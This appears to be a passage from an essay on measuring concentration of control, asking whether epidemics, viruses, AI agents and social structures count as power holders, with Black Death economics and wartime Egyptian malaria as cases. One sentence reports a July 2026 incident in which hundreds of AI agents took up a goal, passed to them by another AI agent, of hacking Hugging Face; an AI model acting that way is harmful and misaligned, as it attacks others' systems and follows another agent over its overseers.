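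"Production" also suggests that power exists only when someone uses it, but an official who could close the granaries and never has still has the ability Gilabert describes. Even producing an intended effect is not always enough for control. Suppose an official plans to keep the granaries locked, but is so nervous about it that they accidentally drop the only key down a well before anyone can open the doors. The granaries stay closed as the official intended, but only by accident. Gilabert's condition handles all of these cases better and seems more useful for measuring concentration.

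### Changing what an action leads to

Applying any condition that involves goals requires knowing whether something acts for the sake of an outcome or merely happens to produce it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test by defining agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe will block the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

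The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.70 if it tries to go right and 0.30 if it tries to go left.

The test has two steps. First, an experimenter changes the consequences, for instance by usually putting the cheese on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse now goes left, its behaviour responds to where the cheese is. Second, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice have no effect. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it was adapting because of the effects it expected its choice to have. A similar comparison shows what the mouse wants for its own sake. When its position no longer affects whether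 it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so it wanted the position only as a means to the cheese.

The western official would pass this test. If the stored seed turned out to be mouldy, so that sowing it would ruin the fields, an official who wanted a good harvest would keep the granaries closed. The epidemic in the east would fail it. If machines took over the sowing and sickness no longer affected the harvest, the disease would spread just as before.

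A thermostat also fails, because it would still turn the heater on in a cold room if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They say the same about most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The finished system usually cannot adapt if its actions start to have different consequences, but retraining would produce a different system. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

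The test's result depends on which variables the analyst includes. For example, the paper describes a learning system with one part that acts and another that advises it. The test identifies two agents in a detailed model of this system but only one in a coarser model. Whether a company counts as one holder or many could depend on the same kind of choice, and splitting holders in two can halve Abe's concentration index. The test also fails when two agents want exactly the same thing. If a person and a robot share a goal, it wrongly attributes all their decisions to one agent. It might therefore count a ruler with a thousand perfectly loyal AI systems as a single holder, which would miscount the agents but arguably be the right result for a measure of concentration.

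### The evolving virus

Natural selection also fits behaviour to its consequences. Viruses are an example, though not one that Kenton and colleagues discuss. Suppose people are becoming immune to the common strain of a respiratory virus. Copying errors produce new variants at random. Variants that antibodies recognise poorly infect more people and leave more copies, so after some months they may make up most of the virus in circulation. If people had developed immunity to a different part of the virus, other variants would have taken over.

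A single virus particle fails the test because it cannot adapt. The lineage, meaning all the descendants of one strain, seems to pass if its behaviour is the mix of variants in circulation, since that mix changes when mutations have different consequences. The lineage also passes the second step, because if all variants spread equally well, the mix would drift at random and stop responding to immunity. Like the thermostat, the virus looks like an agent only when considered together with the process that shaped it.

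But the lineage adapts to what helps it spread, and the harvest plays no part in this. If machines took over the sowing, selection would favour the same variants as before. Even if bad harvests drove hungry people into crowded towns, where infection spreads more easily, the crowding would help most variants alike, not favour those that damaged farming most. A measure that covers harvests therefore shouldn't count the virus as a holder of control, even under this generous test. The virus has a better claim if the measure covers which strain people catch.

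It is open to dispute whether the lineage has goals even in that narrower domain. *Mind Everywhere* follows the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, and accepts cells and social groups as possible agents. A virus can escape antibodies through many different mutations, which looks like using different means. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than explanations of the underlying steps, and can suggest hypotheses. For example, a researcher who thinks of a virus as trying to evade a vaccine will know roughly which mutations to look for. Describing a virus as having goals is therefore useful, but that doesn't show that it has them.

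Several facts count against treating a virus lineage as an agent. *Mind Everywhere* also requires an agent's parts to be integrated well enough to achieve goals on a different scale from their own, and the variants in a lineage mostly compete. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (Watson, 2023) associates goal-directed behaviour with delayed gratification, which means giving up something in the short term to resolve conflicts among a system's parts. Selection instead favours whichever variant spreads best now, even if it will soon run out of people to infect. The virus also cannot respond to news. An official who hears that the seed is mouldy can change the plan the next day, but selection works only after some variants have left more copies than others.

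The virus's lack of foresight does not by itself show that it has no goals, because the mouse may also need repeated trials. But the same mouse changes its choice, whereas the virus changes when some variants die out and others replace them. Together these points seem enough to deny that the virus has goals, and so to exclude it from any list of control holders that requires goals.

A vaccination campaign can change which variants of a virus spread, whereas raising a town's flood walls doesn't make the next storm heavier. A health ministry should therefore plan for a virus partly as it would for an opponent. The worst-case reasoning that Oberman applied to advisers made little sense for an ordinary outbreak, but it makes more sense when countermeasures can change which variants spread.

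The table applies the six conditions, and the test from *Discovering Agents*, to five candidates.

| Condition | Epidemic | Evolving virus | Thermostat | Company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulates by feedback | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has goals | No | Only as shorthand | Not its own | Yes | Yes, often given by others |
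| Could do otherwise | No | Varies at random | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acts voluntarily | No | No | No | Yes, through its people | Disputed |
| Acts on intentions | No | No | No | Yes, through its people | Disputed |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects | No | Yes, as a lineage | Only with its designers | Yes | If it can learn or reason in use |

The virus regulates only in part, because selection feeds consequences back into the mix of variants but does not hold anything at a set level. The company meets every condition, although one could object that its managers, rather than the company itself, have the will and intentions.

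AI agents are the hardest to classify. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers the objection that software cannot have goals and that any goal belongs to its operator. He accepts this for calculators and compilers. For AI agents, he finds it increasingly useful to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the AI platform Hugging Face. They got this goal from another AI agent rather than from a human, so it would be hard to say that it belonged to an operator.

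### Measuring goal-directedness

Psychologists have long had a way to distinguish goals from habits. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that if the rat stops going to the old place after little retraining, researchers take this as evidence that it had a goal and was not acting from habit.

One way to measure goal-directedness in AI systems is to test how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Random behaviour gets the lowest score, and always taking the uniquely best action gets the highest. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test this measure on odd cases, such as a stone in a maze. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is as good as any open to it. MacDermott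 and colleagues can exclude the stone by ruling that nothing is goal-directed towards what it cannot affect, and the same rule would also exclude an epidemic that can take only one course.

This approach can confuse a lack of ability with a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a system does with what it could do. In their formula,

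GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its capabilities − random performance).

In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, the model achieves 16, and its skill at measuring blocks would allow 17. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieves half the improvement over random choice that its skill allows. A less skilled model would score 1 if it made full use of the skill it had.

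Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most did not make full use of their capabilities. The models measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each one. Newer models may well score higher, but the study's main limitation for measuring control would remain, because it covers only the goal in the instructions. A model that pursues its user's goal with full effort gets a perfect score, even though the user may be the one in control.

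Behaviour can also mislead an observer about which goal a system has. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small grids to reach a target square. Some grids contained a key that served no purpose. In one set of grids, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. An observer might conclude that collecting keys was one of its goals. The researchers therefore also examined the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of its position and the target's. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is better evidence of a goal than success alone, because a system with a faulty map can pursue its goal and still fail to reach it.

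Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internals will settle whether it has goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, and did no better than chance. This shows that the same goal can take many internal forms, but it is weak evidence against the method of Arghal and colleagues, who studied the activity of a single model while it worked. Rajcic and Søgaard also object more generally that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

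### Weighting shares by degree of agency

Levine writes that "agency comes in degrees", from a thermostat to a chess engine that plans many moves ahead to a human. If so, simply including or excluding each candidate seems crude. One could instead multiply each candidate's control score by a weight between 0 (no agency) and 1 (full agency) before computing the shares.

On Dahl's measure, the official and the epidemic scored equally, which gave a concentration index of 0.50. If the official keeps a weight of 1 and the other candidate is an evolving virus with a weight of 0.3, the index is about 0.65. It rises to 0.83 if the virus has a weight of 0.1, and to 1.00 if it has a weight of 0. Weighting avoids a sudden jump between the two extremes, but the result depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

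Existing scales of agency are not suitable as weights to multiply by. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari, based partly on American case law about intent, that assigns AI systems to levels of purpose. A system at level 0 only reacts. At level 1 it can restate a goal but is easily diverted, and at level 2 it keeps a goal within a single context. The levels rank systems, but nothing suggests that level 2 is twice as much agency as level 1. The score from Everitt and colleagues is a fraction, but it measures effort. A lazy official who uses half of the available capacity would get half the weight of one who uses all of it, even though the lazy official could start trying tomorrow and so has just as much power today.

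Weighting shares of control by agency also combines effect and agency into one number, though a reader may want to know them separately. A virus with a large effect and little agency can have the same share as an official with a small effect and full agency, even though the right response to the virus might be a vaccine and the right response to the official an election. If the shares must still add up to one, lowering the virus's share raises the official's, so the official seems to have gained control without doing anything.

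Weighting shares of control by agency would be hardest to defend among people. Some people plan further ahead than others, and illness or exhaustion can make anyone less able to pursue a goal. A measure that gave people smaller shares for these reasons would count their votes for less, even where the law and the vote count treat them equally. One could give every person a weight of 1 and use fractions only for other possible holders of control, but then the weights would no longer track agency wherever it occurs.

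Using degrees of agency only to decide who goes on the list avoids these problems. Chiappetta and Mahari similarly use their levels as thresholds for managing the risks of AI systems. But a threshold brings back the sudden jump, because a candidate close to it can move the index from 0.50 to 1.00. Publishing the index both with and without such candidates would at least show readers how much it depends on where the threshold is set.

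## Epidemics and other natural processes

An epidemic can affect control in three ways. It can determine outcomes directly, such as who dies in a town or whether a harvest fails. It can change which people hold power, for example by killing a landowner's heirs or making labourers scarce. It can also reduce how much control people have. In the harvest example, the official lost more than nine tenths of their control over the harvest when disease spread to the western district, and nobody else gained that control.

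An epidemic can shift power between people, reduce everyone's ability to steer outcomes, or settle outcomes directly. Only the last makes it look like a holder of control. When power moves from landlords to labourers, those two groups are the holders both before and after. When everyone becomes less able to steer outcomes, there is less control overall, but that is no reason to think the epidemic has gained it. The three effects often occur together, as they did in the fourteenth century.

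### The Black Death

The Black Death was an outbreak of plague that reached Sicily in October 1347 on ships carrying Genoese merchants from the Crimea. Alfani's *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times* estimates that it had killed up to 50 million people in Europe and the Mediterranean by 1352, about half the population. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reports that Florence and Venice each lost about 60 per cent of their people while Milan escaped fairly lightly, and that such differences were largely a matter of chance. Governments could do little, because doctors had no experience of plague and quarantines came only decades later. Among natural processes, the Black Death is the strongest candidate for a holder of control during the years when it was killing people.

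The plague also changed the position of the survivors. Alfani explains how with a simple model of a farming economy, in which output Y depends on technology A, land R and labour L:

Y = A × R^α × L^β, with α + β = 1.

If landowners and labourers each receive what one more unit of land or labour would add to output, then rent is r = αY/R and the wage is w = βY/L. Dividing one by the other gives

r/w = (α/β) × (L/R).

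If half the labourers die and the land remains, the ratio of rent to wages halves. With α = 0.4 (an invented figure), wages rise by about 32 per cent and rents fall by about 34 per cent. The plague enters this model only as a fall in L, and the parties are the labourers, who gain, and the landowners, who lose.

Wages rose in much of Europe. England passed laws in 1349 and 1351 to hold them down, but Cohn, in *Paradoxes of Inequality in Renaissance Italy*, reports that the laws failed to stop nominal wages rising. Real wages in England grew by the same percentage as in the Low Countries, which had no national wage controls.

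Alfani found from Italian property tax records that wealth also became more equal. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, he puts the share of the richest tenth on the eve of the Black Death at about 65 per cent. *The top rich in Europe in the long run of history* (Alfani 2017) estimates that the richest tenth then lost between 15 and 20 per cent of all wealth, which would leave them with roughly 45 to 50 per cent. They regained their old share only in the second half of the seventeenth century. The estimates for this period come from just two Italian states, centred on Florence and Piedmont.

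The Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone owns the same amount to 1 when one household owns everything, also fell. In Italy it went from just over 0.7 to about 0.62 or 0.63, according to Alfani's *Inequality in history* (2024). In the Tuscan city of Prato it fell from 0.703 in 1325 to 0.487 in 1356, but by 1402 it had climbed to 0.743. Inheritance law was part of the reason for the fall. Most families divided property among their heirs, so deaths broke up large estates. Many survivors inherited land they could not work and wanted to sell, and labourers with higher wages could buy some of it.

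A measure limited to agents can record all of this as a fall in the landlords' share and a rise in the labourers'. Part of the labourers' gain was luck in Barry's sense, since they did nothing to bring it about, but bargaining strength is a source of power however it is acquired. Wealth is only a rough guide to power, though. Cohn finds that Italian artisans grew richer in the century after the plague, but their guilds lost power and they took less part in legislative assemblies. The measured concentration of political control might therefore have risen while that of wealth fell.

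### Where labourers did not gain

Heavy mortality did not always help labourers. In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) studied three later plagues in Estonia, the last of which killed an estimated 57 per cent of the population in 1710–12. Raster used thousands of records of the work that serfs owed their lords, and the large differences in deaths between places, to estimate the effect of losing labourers. Lords responded to the scarcity by demanding substantially more forced labour, especially where serfs had fewer alternatives. They could do so because they controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways.

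Something similar seems to have happened in Mexico, where disease may have cut the population of some areas by over 80 per cent after the Spanish conquest. Wages stayed flat throughout the sixteenth century, probably because the Spanish relied on forced labour. They rose only in the early seventeenth century, when the labour market became freer.

The Black Death affected Spain differently because Spain already had plenty of land and few people. Losing people disrupted towns and trade without relieving any pressure on the land. Alfani cites estimates that income inequality there grew for about four decades.

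Wealthy families in northern Italy learned from the Black Death and increasingly used legal arrangements that passed properties undivided from one generation to the next. When plague returned in 1630, it killed 46 per cent of the people of Milan, but real wages did not rise. Alfani suggests that demand for labour fell along with supply, because skilled workers and organisers of production had died and owners were moving their money from manufacturing into land. In the small city of Ivrea, wealth inequality fell during the plague but was above its old level by 1632.

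Mortality alone cannot explain these differences. Padua lost 59 per cent of its people in 1630, more than Prato had lost in the Black Death, yet its wealth did not become more equal. Much of the difference came from what lords, heirs and lawmakers could do. Counting the plague as a holder of control would add a large holder in Padua, Prato and Estonia, which could hide that ordinary people gained in one place and lost in another.

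### The mosquito in wartime Egypt

The best case for listing natural processes as holders of control comes from events in which nature and people are hard to separate. "Can the Mosquito Speak?", a chapter of *Rule of Experts* (Mitchell, 2002), describes one such event. In 1942, while British and German armies were fighting in northern Egypt, mosquitoes carrying a deadly form of malaria arrived from Sudan. By 1944, 750,000 people had caught malaria, according to *M Is for Mosquito* (Ahuja, 2021). A doctor in one southern town reported 80 to 90 deaths a day.

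The mosquito flies only about two miles, so it needed transport to spread farther, and the war had increased river and air traffic from the south. Dams on the Nile had created new places for it to breed. They had also ended the yearly flood that left fertile silt on most of the fields, so farmers depended on artificial nitrates. The war cut off the German supply, and other manufacturers were using their nitrates for explosives. Yields of wheat and other crops fell by as much as a quarter. Hungry people were more likely to die of malaria, and many households with malaria were too sick to bring in the harvest.

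Mitchell objects that social scientists decide in advance who counts as an agent, and treat rivers, insects and chemicals as mere tools or obstacles. He includes the mosquito, the parasite, the river and the chemistry of nitrates among the agencies at work in Egypt, and argues that human agency is itself an incomplete product of such agencies combining. One example is Ahmad Abbud, who controlled Egypt's sugar industry and became one of the richest men in the world. Abbud made his money from irrigation contracts, cane and a state-protected monopoly, and hoped to make fertiliser with electricity from the Aswan dam. In Mitchell's view, crediting this success to Abbud's skill ignores what made his calculations possible.

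The French sociologist Bruno Latour claimed more generally in *Reassembling the Social* (2005) that anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs is an actor. This definition clearly includes the mosquito. It also includes a kettle, one of Latour's own examples, because boiling water with a kettle is not the same activity as boiling it without one.

This could support a strong argument for including the mosquito in a measure of control over wartime Egypt. If the measure lists only ministers, generals and landowners, it divides all control among them and overstates how much of what happened was their doing. The people involved barely understood these events. The engineers who built the dams had not considered that mosquitoes might use them, and the British command did not plan an epidemic.

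### Explaining an event and holding power

This argument shows that an explanation of the Egyptian disaster has to include the mosquito, but not that the mosquito held power. An explanation should name whatever made a difference, including the wartime shortage of quinine, while a list of holders helps people find out whose choices could have changed the outcome. The worry about overstating human control is a good reason to leave part of some outcomes unassigned, but not to assign that part to the mosquito.

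Mitchell's account doesn't fit well with giving the mosquito a share. He remarks that the parasite did not set out to kill its victims, whom it needs as hosts. He also denies that nature determined what happened to Egyptian society. People had been channelling and storing the Nile long before the Aswan dam, so the river was already as much social and technical as natural. If so, there is no separate natural party to receive a share. The epidemic would probably have been much milder without any one of the dams, the wartime traffic or the shortage of nitrates. A test that removes one factor at a time could therefore assign most of the deaths to each, and the shares would add up to far more than one.

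Latour's work doesn't support listing the mosquito either. In *The Powers of Association* (1986), he argued that nobody can possess power, because an order achieves nothing unless other people carry it out. His example was Amin Gemayel, president of Lebanon during its civil war, who officially had power over the country although hardly anyone acted on his orders. Anyone who cites Latour's account of action to add the mosquito to a list of holders is ignoring his account of power, under which the list would be empty.

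The problem with shares also applies to people, since no general or landowner caused the epidemic alone. But one can ask what would have happened if a particular person had decided differently, whereas mosquitoes don't make decisions. Mosquitoes still matter to the calculation, because a health minister's control over deaths depends on how far the insects travel and what kills them.

### Natural obstacles and freedom

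Political philosophers have a similar dispute about freedom. Suppose a flood cuts one village off from its market for a month, and a militia closes the only road out of another for just as long. People in both villages have the same options, but philosophers disagree about whether they are equally unfree.

Philip Pettit's account implies that natural processes do not hold control, because it ties unfreedom to being at the mercy of someone else's will. In *Republicanism* (1997), he calls this domination and argues that only an agent can dominate. A flood that washes out a village's bridge reduces what the villagers can do with their freedom but doesn't put them at anyone's mercy. A militia that controls the bridge does, even on days when it lets everyone through. Floods still matter to Pettit because they narrow the range of choices that people can make without domination, which gives the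 state a reason to reduce such obstacles. But the two problems need different remedies, such as a new bridge after the flood and disarmament for the militia.

Other philosophers count obstacles to freedom whatever their source. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion, and applied the definition to water held in by its banks as well as to people in chains. Philippe Van Parijs, in *Real Freedom for All* (1995), argues that real freedom requires the means to do things as well as the right to do them, so anything that reduces a person's options can reduce their freedom. This view has some force, because a villager who cannot sell any grain loses just as much whether the river or the militia is the obstacle. A government that cared only about human obstacles might never build the bridge.

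Even if all obstacles reduce freedom in the same way, they need not all hold power. Theories of freedom concern the person who faces the obstacle, while a measure of power concentration concerns whoever can create or remove it. One can agree with Van Parijs that the flood makes the villagers less free without counting the river as a holder of power. Hobbes wrote that a man kept in bed by sickness lacks the power to move, not the liberty, but he didn't suggest that the sickness had gained that power.

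### Diseases that people cause, spread or fail to stop

The epidemic in Egypt is harder to classify than the flood or the militia because people helped to cause it, carried it north and prolonged it. A reasonable test of control is whether someone could have changed the effects of the disease by a decision open to them, and knew enough to make it. This test applies Gilabert's idea of voluntary control to disease.

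The engineers who built the dams fail this test, so they had influence over malaria but no control. This changed once people knew more. Mitchell cites a private report from 1942 in which the British acknowledged that the surest way to restore Egyptians' health would be to destroy the dams and return to the old form of irrigation. Anyone who knew this and could have removed the dams had some control over the disease, even if there were good reasons to keep them.

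The same test applies to spreading a disease. The Genoese merchants who brought plague to Sicily made an enormous difference, but nobody at the time understood how plague spread. In Egypt, malaria teams poured diesel oil on pools to kill mosquito larvae, and people stole some of it because it could fuel irrigation pumps. The thieves probably understood the consequences better than the merchants did, but each theft could have made only a small difference.

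The clearest case of control in Egypt came when the British blocked a plan to stop the disease. Fred Soper, an American malaria expert who had eradicated the same mosquito from Brazil, drew up the plan to eradicate it from Egypt. The British did not want American influence in Egyptian politics and forced the government to shelve the plan. After a much worse outbreak in 1943–44, they dropped their objections, and Egyptian teams destroyed the last larvae in February 1945. The British therefore had some control over the second outbreak. To see how one might measure that control, suppose that 1,000 people in a district would die without the plan and 400 with it. Whoever can block the plan controls whether 600 people die. The other 400 deaths are outside anyone's control, unless someone has a plan that would prevent some of them.

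An official who never opens the plan has as much control as one who reads it and rejects it, because the same number of lives depends on each of them.

Control is different from responsibility. *Constraints on Freedom* (1983), by the political theorist David Miller, argues that an obstacle limits someone's freedom if another person is morally responsible for it, which can include a person who neglected a duty to remove it. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but having a duty to do something does not make a person able to do it. A health inspector with a duty to treat malaria but no quinine has almost no control over who dies, while a smuggler with a warehouse full of quinine has a good deal.

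People's control over a disease can also change over time. In 1348, nobody in Florence knew how to stop the plague. By 1630, Italian cities had quarantines, isolation hospitals and permanent health boards, so the people who ran them had some control over how many people died. Medical progress can therefore increase officials' control even if they never sought it. A measure should record this as a real increase, because an official who decides which towns receive a vaccine first has a power that no medieval ruler had.

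Even when people cannot stop a disease, they may control who suffers most from it. Alfani notes that government policies during plagues commonly increased deaths among the poor. In Egypt, workers on the sugar estates had the highest casualty rates, while none of the officials, medical workers or wealthy volunteers from Cairo died. The owners had expanded their cane fields by as much as 30 per cent during the war, although food was short. Mitchell reports that Abbud secured the dismissal of a minister who had tried to ration sugar, and obtained fertiliser officially meant for other crops. A measure that assigned all the estate deaths to the mosquito would understate Abbud's share of control.

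## Social structures and power that no one exercises

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver sent to knock down his house. The driver replies that he will lose his job if he refuses, and that if the farmer kills him, another driver will come. His orders came from the bank. The farmer says he will go after the bank's president and directors, but the driver has heard that they have orders from the East to make the land profitable or close. When the farmer asks whom he can shoot, the driver says that maybe there is nobody.

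In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Steven Lukes and the political scientist Clarissa Hayward use this scene to illustrate a disagreement about power. Both think that social constraints limit what people like the farmer can do, and that these constraints could have been different. But Hayward thinks a social structure can be a source of power, while Lukes thinks only agents can. Social structures are lasting networks of roles, norms and incentives that shape what happens to the people within them, who here include the driver, the bank and its investors. If Hayward is right, there is a case for adding structures to the list of holders of control.

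### Why Lukes ties power to responsibility

Lukes (2005), in *Power*, attributes power only to agents, which can be people or organised groups such as states and associations. The agent must be able to act differently, and acting differently must significantly affect other people's interests. The agent must also be able to find out what those effects are. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its managers don't know about the danger, because they could have investigated. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

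For Lukes, a person can have power without intending anything or even acting. An official who could relieve a housing shortage but never thinks about it has power over the people who need homes. But the tractor driver has no power over whether the farmer's house stands, because another driver would replace him if he refused. The bank's directors may have some, if they could afford to leave the farmer alone.

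One reason for counting only agents as holders of power is that power would otherwise lose its connection with choice. The Marxist theorist Nicos Poulantzas defined power as an effect of structures. Lukes objects that this hides the difference between people who could have acted otherwise and those who could not. If structures determined everything, nobody would have power. He also warns against the "paranoid fallacy" of assuming that whenever people lack power, someone powerful must have arranged it.

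The other reason is that identifying who has power helps establish who is responsible, and powerful people often try to escape responsibility by blaming the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. In the dialogue, Lukes contrasts this with a Michigan sheriff who ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending food, medicine and a rescue team. The comparison is loose, since sending supplies raises fewer legal questions than sending troops. But checking what others did under similar constraints is a sensible way to test a claim of powerlessness. Lukes admits that facts alone will not settle where structural limits end and power begins, so two researchers could agree on every event in New Orleans and still give Rumsfeld different control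 shares.

### Constraints that people could change together

Hayward's main example is housing in older American cities, which Lukes had also used. Lukes counts a landlord who discriminates against Black tenants as powerful, but treats the combined effect of many people buying, selling and lending for their own reasons as structural. During the twentieth century, many factories and white middle-class families left these cities for the suburbs or newer cities. The tax base shrank just as large numbers of Black Americans arrived from the rural South and needed affordable homes. Nobody planned this result, and most people would not blame a family for moving.

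Hayward replies that government choices encouraged this pattern. The Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing until the early 1960s, and less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to Black Americans. At that time, one could name the officials responsible. By 2008 no government agency discriminated in this way. But the programme had given white homeowners an interest in property values and exclusive neighbourhoods, and local zoning rules still protected that interest. If power requires a responsible agent, some of this exclusion stopped being an effect of power when the discriminatory policy ended, even though it could be just as effective at keeping a family out.

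In Hayward's view, structures penalise some choices and reward others, so most people behave predictably even though no one is forced to act in a particular way. A suburban official, for example, is free to vote for cheap flats, but the official's voters want to protect their property and keep taxes low, neighbouring suburbs are competing for the same wealthy residents, and the people who would rent the flats live elsewhere and cannot vote in the suburb's elections.

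Hayward worries that people who look only for culprits will overlook constraints like these, or conclude that nothing is wrong because nobody behaved badly. She adopts Iris Marion Young's idea of political responsibility, which people share when they jointly contribute to an outcome, even if none of them is at fault. It obliges them to try to change the outcome together, for example by limiting the suburbs' freedom to set their own zoning rules.

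Lukes answers that people can study a constraint and campaign against it without calling it power, and that Hayward's remedy relies on agents acting together. He also accepts that anyone who could help remove a constraint has power to that extent, even if they did nothing to cause it. A state legislature that could overrule local zoning would therefore count as powerful. This removes much of the disagreement, because some legislature, court or movement could change many of the constraints that concern Hayward. The hard cases are rules that only a very large group could change, when its members have no way to organise.

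### Three forms of power

Burns, Hall and McGinty (2016), in *The Social Power Paradigm*, make a more systematic case for inclusion. They criticise Lukes for leaving the material world out of his theory, and distinguish three forms of power by how each one works:

- Agential power works through what agents do to one another, usually with some intention, as when an employer offers a bonus or threatens dismissal.
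- Social structural power works through procedures and the rules people have learned. A driver stops at a red light even when no police officer is watching. People often designed these rules for a purpose, but the rules can go on working without anyone directing them.
- Material power works through things like climate, geography and disease, without intention or design.

The argument for including all three is that power is a kind of causation, so a theory of power should identify every mechanism that shapes what people do. Several mechanisms usually operate together. A nuclear accident, for example, may result from a failed part, maintenance that the organisation delayed and an operator's mistake. An investigation that considered only the operator would miss most of the explanation.

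Burns and colleagues list measures of nature's powers: the Fujita scale for tornadoes, the Richter scale for earthquakes and, for a microbe's virulence, the dose that kills half of a test population. These measures do not provide shares of control. A lethal dose has no common unit with a senator's influence on a vote, and it gets smaller as the microbe gets deadlier. It also depends on who catches the disease, since Burns and colleagues note that age, genes and past vaccination all affect virulence.

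Dividing control among the three forms would be difficult even with a common unit, because one could attribute the whole accident to any one of the failed part, the delay and the mistake, much as one could blame most of the malaria deaths in Egypt on any one of several causes. The scheme is therefore more useful as a checklist for explaining events than as a list of holders of control.

Burns and colleagues' most useful idea for measuring concentration is meta-power, the power to establish or change the rules under which others act. A measure based on everyday decisions can easily miss it. For example, if zoning rules determine who can live in a suburb, a researcher should also ask who could rewrite those rules.

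### Rule by nobody

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that a structure could rule people even when nobody was in charge of it. In *On Violence* (1969), she describes bureaucracy as an intricate system of offices in which no person or group is answerable for what happens, and calls it "rule by Nobody". Political thinkers traditionally defined tyranny as government that does not have to account for itself. Arendt argues that rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind by that standard, because there is no one left to ask. In a passage published in The New York Review of Books, she writes that rule by nobody "is not no-rule", and that there is "a tyranny without a tyrant" where everyone is equally powerless.

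Arendt defines power as people's ability to act together, and says it belongs to a group only as long as the group stays together. She reserves the word "force" for nature and circumstances, including the energy that social movements release. On her definitions, a bureaucracy can rule people without having power, so its rule is not necessarily a reason to list it as a very large holder of control.

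Arendt's description also exposes a weakness in concentration indices. Suppose ten million people live under a bureaucracy and each has the same tiny amount of control. The sum of their squared shares is one ten-millionth, the lowest possible value for a population of that size. By this measure, power would be almost perfectly dispersed under what Arendt considered the worst kind of tyranny. If nobody had any control, the index couldn't be calculated because there would be no shares.

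Few real bureaucracies fit her description completely, because a minister or a legislature can usually change the rules. Even if no clerk had any choice about rejecting a person's benefit claim, someone else may have.

### Keeping power for relations between agents

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, accepts that ordinary language lets people speak of the power of structures, and that structures can affect people in ways that would count as an exercise of power if someone had decided on them. But he thinks power is most usefully understood as a relation between agents, because no other concept describes one agent's power over another, while other concepts can describe how structures distribute prospects and opportunities.

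Lazar argues that a theory of power between agents still needs an account of structures, because they often determine who has power over whom. His example is the United States, where he thinks the legal system and the police put White Americans in a position of power over Black Americans. In a measure that follows Lazar, structures would therefore affect the size of people's shares of control without having shares of their own.

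An invented example can test whether such a measure loses information. In each of two towns, 100 poor families are looking for a home and 40 of them find none. In the northern town, a landlord with many empty flats turns the 40 families away because of their religion. In the southern town, landlords accept anyone who can pay, but an old zoning rule has kept homes scarce and rents high. Under Lazar's approach, the northern landlord has power over 40 families, and no landlord in the south has such power. The share of families left without a home, measured separately, is 40 per cent in both towns. Together, the two figures show that the hardship is equal but that only the northern families have a landlord to sue. If the zoning rule were listed as a holder, each town would appear to have one large holder, and the measure would no longer show this difference.

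However, the two figures don't show whether anyone could change the outcome. Suppose that in a mountain town, 40 of 100 families have no home because there is no flat land left to build on. The results would look the same as in the southern town, even though the southern council could repeal its zoning rule and the mountain town's council could not create more flat land. Hayward fears losing this information. A researcher can recover it by asking who could change the rule, as the idea of meta-power suggests. If the southern council could repeal it by a majority vote, the councillors have some control over those 40 homes, even if nobody has ever proposed a repeal.

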